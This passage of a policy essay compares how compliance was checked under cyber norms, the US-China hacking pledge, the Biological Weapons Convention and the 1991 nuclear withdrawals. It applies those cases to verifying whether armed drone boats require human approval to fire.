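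The norms may have done more to change how governments prepare for and respond to attacks. In *A UN Effect?*, Pawlak and Rupp (2026) argue that the norms' effect depends mainly on how governments put them into practice, and they examine how the European Union has done so. Under one norm, as worded in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021), a state that has been attacked should consider "all relevant information" about the incident, including its wider context, its consequences and the difficulty of working out who was responsible. A government can follow this norm without inspecting anybody, and if its rivals know it does so, they have less reason to fear hasty retaliation.

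The infrastructure norm leaves a gap for hidden preparations. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so they could sabotage the networks in a war. China denied it. Access alone damages nothing, so even if the report is right, China may not have broken the norm. A navy could similarly install software that lets its drone boats fire without approval and leave it switched off until a war.

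UNIDIR has begun to study what military AI could borrow from cyber norms. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines lessons for future talks, with attention to cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. Those lessons may not be simple to apply. UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* cautions that even the use of AI in cyber security does not clearly fit the existing framework. The norm on investigating incidents would probably carry over best. If a Chinese drone boat rammed an American one, the norm would commit American officials to consider jamming and malfunction before deciding that Beijing had ordered an attack.

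### The US-China pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets and other intellectual property for economic advantage, or knowingly help anyone else to do so. The pledge did not cover spying for military or political purposes. It provided for no inspectors, but American companies could examine their own networks, and the security firms they hired could compare findings across clients.

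One of these firms, FireEye, studied 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 break-ins by these groups since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its word.

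But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. In May 2014 the United States had indicted five Chinese officers for commercial hacking. Xi was bringing China's scattered hacking units under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends. FireEye concluded that the pledge was one in a series of changes that had been under way for years. Hacking dropped further just before Xi's visit to Washington, which FireEye thought China might have arranged to avoid bad publicity.

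The United States had also threatened sanctions. A week before the visit, Obama said publicly that he was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on the relationship if China did not change course. China may have made the pledge to avoid sanctions. In that case, the pledge was informative mainly because of the threatened penalty, and would become less so if that threat weakened.

The fall may also have been smaller than it looked. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* quotes Greg Austin, who has written a book on Chinese cyber policy, as saying that China had probably moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage to more precise theft. Precise thefts are harder to count. Victims can also take months to notice a break-in, so counts for the most recent months tend to be too low, although this cannot explain a decline that had lasted two years. Some of the hackers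 had only changed targets. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016) cites a researcher at the Russian security firm Kaspersky who described a flurry of new espionage against Russia, India, Japan and South Korea.

Even when FireEye found a break-in, it could not always tell whether China had broken the pledge, because that depended on the purpose of the theft, and the evidence of purpose was in China. Thirteen of the groups were still entering company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after September 2015. One was gathering files on navigation software at an American technology company. Either a navy or a company that wanted to sell a rival product could use such files, and FireEye could not see who in China would receive them. The same ambiguity applies to another group, which Google Cloud says has broken into engineering, transport and defence firms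 since at least 2013 to support China's naval modernisation.

In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese men with hacking for a group known as APT10 and said that China had broken its commitment. Britain and other allies joined the accusation, which China rejected. According to the indictment, the group had been breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems since about 2014. If that is right, a large campaign continued throughout the period when China seemed to be keeping its word, and the United States did not accuse China over it until more than three years after the pledge.

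By the end of 2018 China and the United States were also in a trade war, so China had less goodwill to lose by stealing. A government restrained only by the value of future cooperation would steal more in that situation. But American officials also had less reason to stay silent about thefts they had known of for some time, and the public evidence doesn't show how much of the change was in Chinese conduct and how much was in American disclosure.

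### The Biological Weapons Convention

The cyber promises may have failed because verification was missing, or because states took them lightly when they were not legally binding. The Biological Weapons Convention largely removes the second explanation because it is a treaty. It has no inspections, so its record comes close to isolating the effect of missing verification.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agree never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and to destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful uses (United Nations, 2025). A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

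The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and broke it on a large scale. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons based on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly voiced suspicions the following year but could not prove them, and some American scientists later found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and described the programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after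 the Biological Weapons Convention had come into force.

The lack of inspections also hurt an honest state. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he had believed the American programme was continuing in secret until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found that it was not. Until then, his job had been to match the weapons he thought the United States was hiding.

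Visits helped in the other direction too. In January 1991, British and American experts visited several Soviet institutes. Their hosts hid equipment and denied everything, but the visitors left much more suspicious.

A treaty with inspectors might have stopped the Soviet programme, but the Soviet Union might have refused to sign one, since it generally rejected foreign inspections on its territory at the time. The record of the actual treaty shows that a legal duty was not enough to make Soviet conduct predictable, but it does not show that the two sides could have agreed on terms for verification.

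Governments later tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. A body called the Ad Hoc Group drafted a protocol that would have required members to declare relevant sites and accept visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and that inspectors could learn defence and commercial secrets. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much of the same equipment, so inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart would also learn a lot about the vaccines.

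BWC members set up a new working group in 2022, with verification as one of its seven subjects. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) describes its slow progress. By then 189 states had joined the treaty, and they take decisions by consensus. In December 2024 Russia halted a plan for a special conference to create two less contentious bodies, one for reviewing scientific developments and one for international cooperation. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated October 2025, still listed measures on "compliance and verification" among the matters before the group, 24 years after the protocol failed.

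Instead of inspections, BWC members have agreed since 1986 to submit yearly declarations about relevant laboratories and activities. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, call the declarations a way to make compliance more believable. But an earlier version of the study, *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024), mentions low participation and doubts about whether the submissions are complete and accurate. Participation was below half of the members for most of the system's history and reached roughly half only in the early 2020s. CBW Events (2025) reports that the rate has risen steadily for about a decade, and suggests that some governments may not submit declarations because it is unclear what they achieve.

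That is a higher rate than for the UN's voluntary reports on military spending, which about a third of governments submit. But taking part is weak evidence of honesty. The Soviet Union submitted declarations in the late 1980s that left out the biological weapons work Biopreparat was doing at the time.

Without inspectors, governments also struggle to refute an accusation. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine denied it, and when Russia asked the Security Council for an investigation that November, only China voted with it. The vote ended the request but could not show that the accusation was false. A navy wrongly accused of letting its drone boats fire without approval would have the same difficulty.

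### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

Supporters of voluntary norms have a much better example in tactical nuclear weapons, which are battlefield arms such as nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missiles. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove those on its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar Soviet measures eight days later. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed them for Russia and went somewhat further.

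The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were parallel announcements with no treaty, inspections or agreed counting rules. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, credit them with removing at least 25,000 weapons, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, puts the number withdrawn from service at perhaps 17,000. The difference of about 8,000 suggests that outsiders could confirm little about the cuts.

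The withdrawals were also fast. The United States brought its weapons back in 1992, although it took until 2003 to finish destroying those it had promised to eliminate. In December 1991 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to send all the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by 1 July 1992. They met the deadline even though the Soviet Union broke up four days after the promise, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*.

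What happened inside Russia is less certain. In 2004 Russian diplomats said Russia had cut its tactical arsenal by 75%, but they never gave the starting number. Outside estimates of the Soviet arsenal in 1991 range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons. A 75% cut would leave between 3,000 and about 5,400, so a government that accepted the Russian percentage would still not know the size of the arsenal to within 2,000 weapons. Russia and NATO began to exchange percentages in 1997, but the exchange stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999.

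The two sides also disagreed about what they had promised. Gorbachev had said that weapons from ships would go into "central storage". The Americans took this to mean storage far from the ships' bases. The Russians meant any store run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, including those at naval bases. Both sides could have kept their promises as they understood them while a Russian crew still had warheads within reach in a crisis. The United States had also allowed itself exceptions, by promising to keep the weapons off its ships only in "normal circumstances".

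Russian statements were a poor guide to Russian conduct. Late in 2004 the foreign ministry said Russia no longer considered itself bound by the pledges, which it called a gesture of goodwill. Sokov and Potter think Russia kept destroying weapons anyway and finished two or three years later. In 2018 Russia declared, for no obvious reason, that the pledges remained "fully relevant".

American judgements changed too. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not reported on several types of warhead, but its 2017 report did not repeat the complaint. Its 2020 report, as quoted by the Washington Times (2020), stated that Russia no longer felt bound to eliminate all nuclear warheads for its ground forces. In 2022 the department found Russia in compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Russia may have changed its conduct between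 2020 and 2022, but the American administration did change. Without an independent count of Russia's warheads, outsiders cannot tell whether the new finding reflects Russian conduct or the change of administration.

The withdrawals succeeded largely because neither government had much reason to cheat. Both feared that Moscow would lose control of its weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. Sokov and Potter describe how an opposition movement in Azerbaijan tried to seize some of them. Both governments also wanted to save money. Gorbachev would have gained little by secretly leaving nuclear shells in a rebellious republic, whatever the Americans did with theirs.

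Restraint was weaker where the weapons were still useful. The Arms Control Association estimates that Russia had about 1,850 tactical nuclear weapons in 2017. Russia has also built missiles, such as the Iskander, that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a neighbour who sees one on a road can't tell which warhead it carries. In 1991 Gorbachev had proposed talks on a binding treaty with verification, but the United States was not ready for them, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved.

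### Which case is closest to a drone boat's software

Checking the software of an armed drone boat is most like checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, because the evidence of a breach lies inside the violator's own facilities and permitted work looks much like forbidden work. The victim of a hack can at least search its own computers for evidence, but a Chinese crew fired on by an American drone boat would find nothing on its own ship to show whether an operator had approved the shot.

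| Case | Where the evidence was | How long outsiders took | Where the comparison with the boat breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks on infrastructure | In the victim's network | From under eleven weeks to almost five years | A hacker can attack from another continent, but a boat has to come close |
| Commercial hacking | In the victim's network, except for the purpose | More than three years before the United States accused China over APT10 | A stolen file may be worth as much to a company as to a navy, but a shot has no commercial use |
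| Soviet biological weapons | In Soviet laboratories | 17 years until Russia admitted it | The programme needed institutes, factories and a large workforce |
| Tactical nuclear weapons | In Russian stores | Still in dispute | Warheads are objects that inspectors could count |

Software is harder to police than biological weapons because fewer people need to know about a breach. Suppose that everyone who knows about a secret breach has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing it in any ten years. If 30,000 people know, the chance that at least one of them talks is about 95% (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰). If only 300 know, including the operators whose consoles no longer require their approval, it is about 3%. These numbers are invented, and many Biopreparat workers did not know what their work was for, but a small group can keep a secret more easily. A software update also can't cause an accident like the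 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people and raised suspicions abroad about the Soviet programme.

Software is easier to monitor in another respect. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war, so foreign governments had no attacks to study. Navies will use drone boats constantly, which gives rivals many chances to look for signs that a boat fired without human approval. Rivals would probably get evidence sooner than foreign governments did about Biopreparat, though most of it would come after the boats had started firing.

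Demand also differs. Most governments have never wanted biological weapons, partly because disease can spread to the side that releases it. Many do want autonomous boats, so a norm on human approval would have to restrain states that could benefit immediately from breaking it.

The other cases fit different promises about military AI. If a boat rams a ship and nobody admits to owning it, governments will have to work out who sent it, much as they do after a cyber attack. The nuclear withdrawals are the best parallel for a promise to keep people in charge of launching nuclear weapons, because most governments have their own reasons to keep that promise. But a government could automate its launch procedure, or undo the change before an inspection, far more quickly and easily than Russia could have rebuilt the thousands of warheads it had dismantled.
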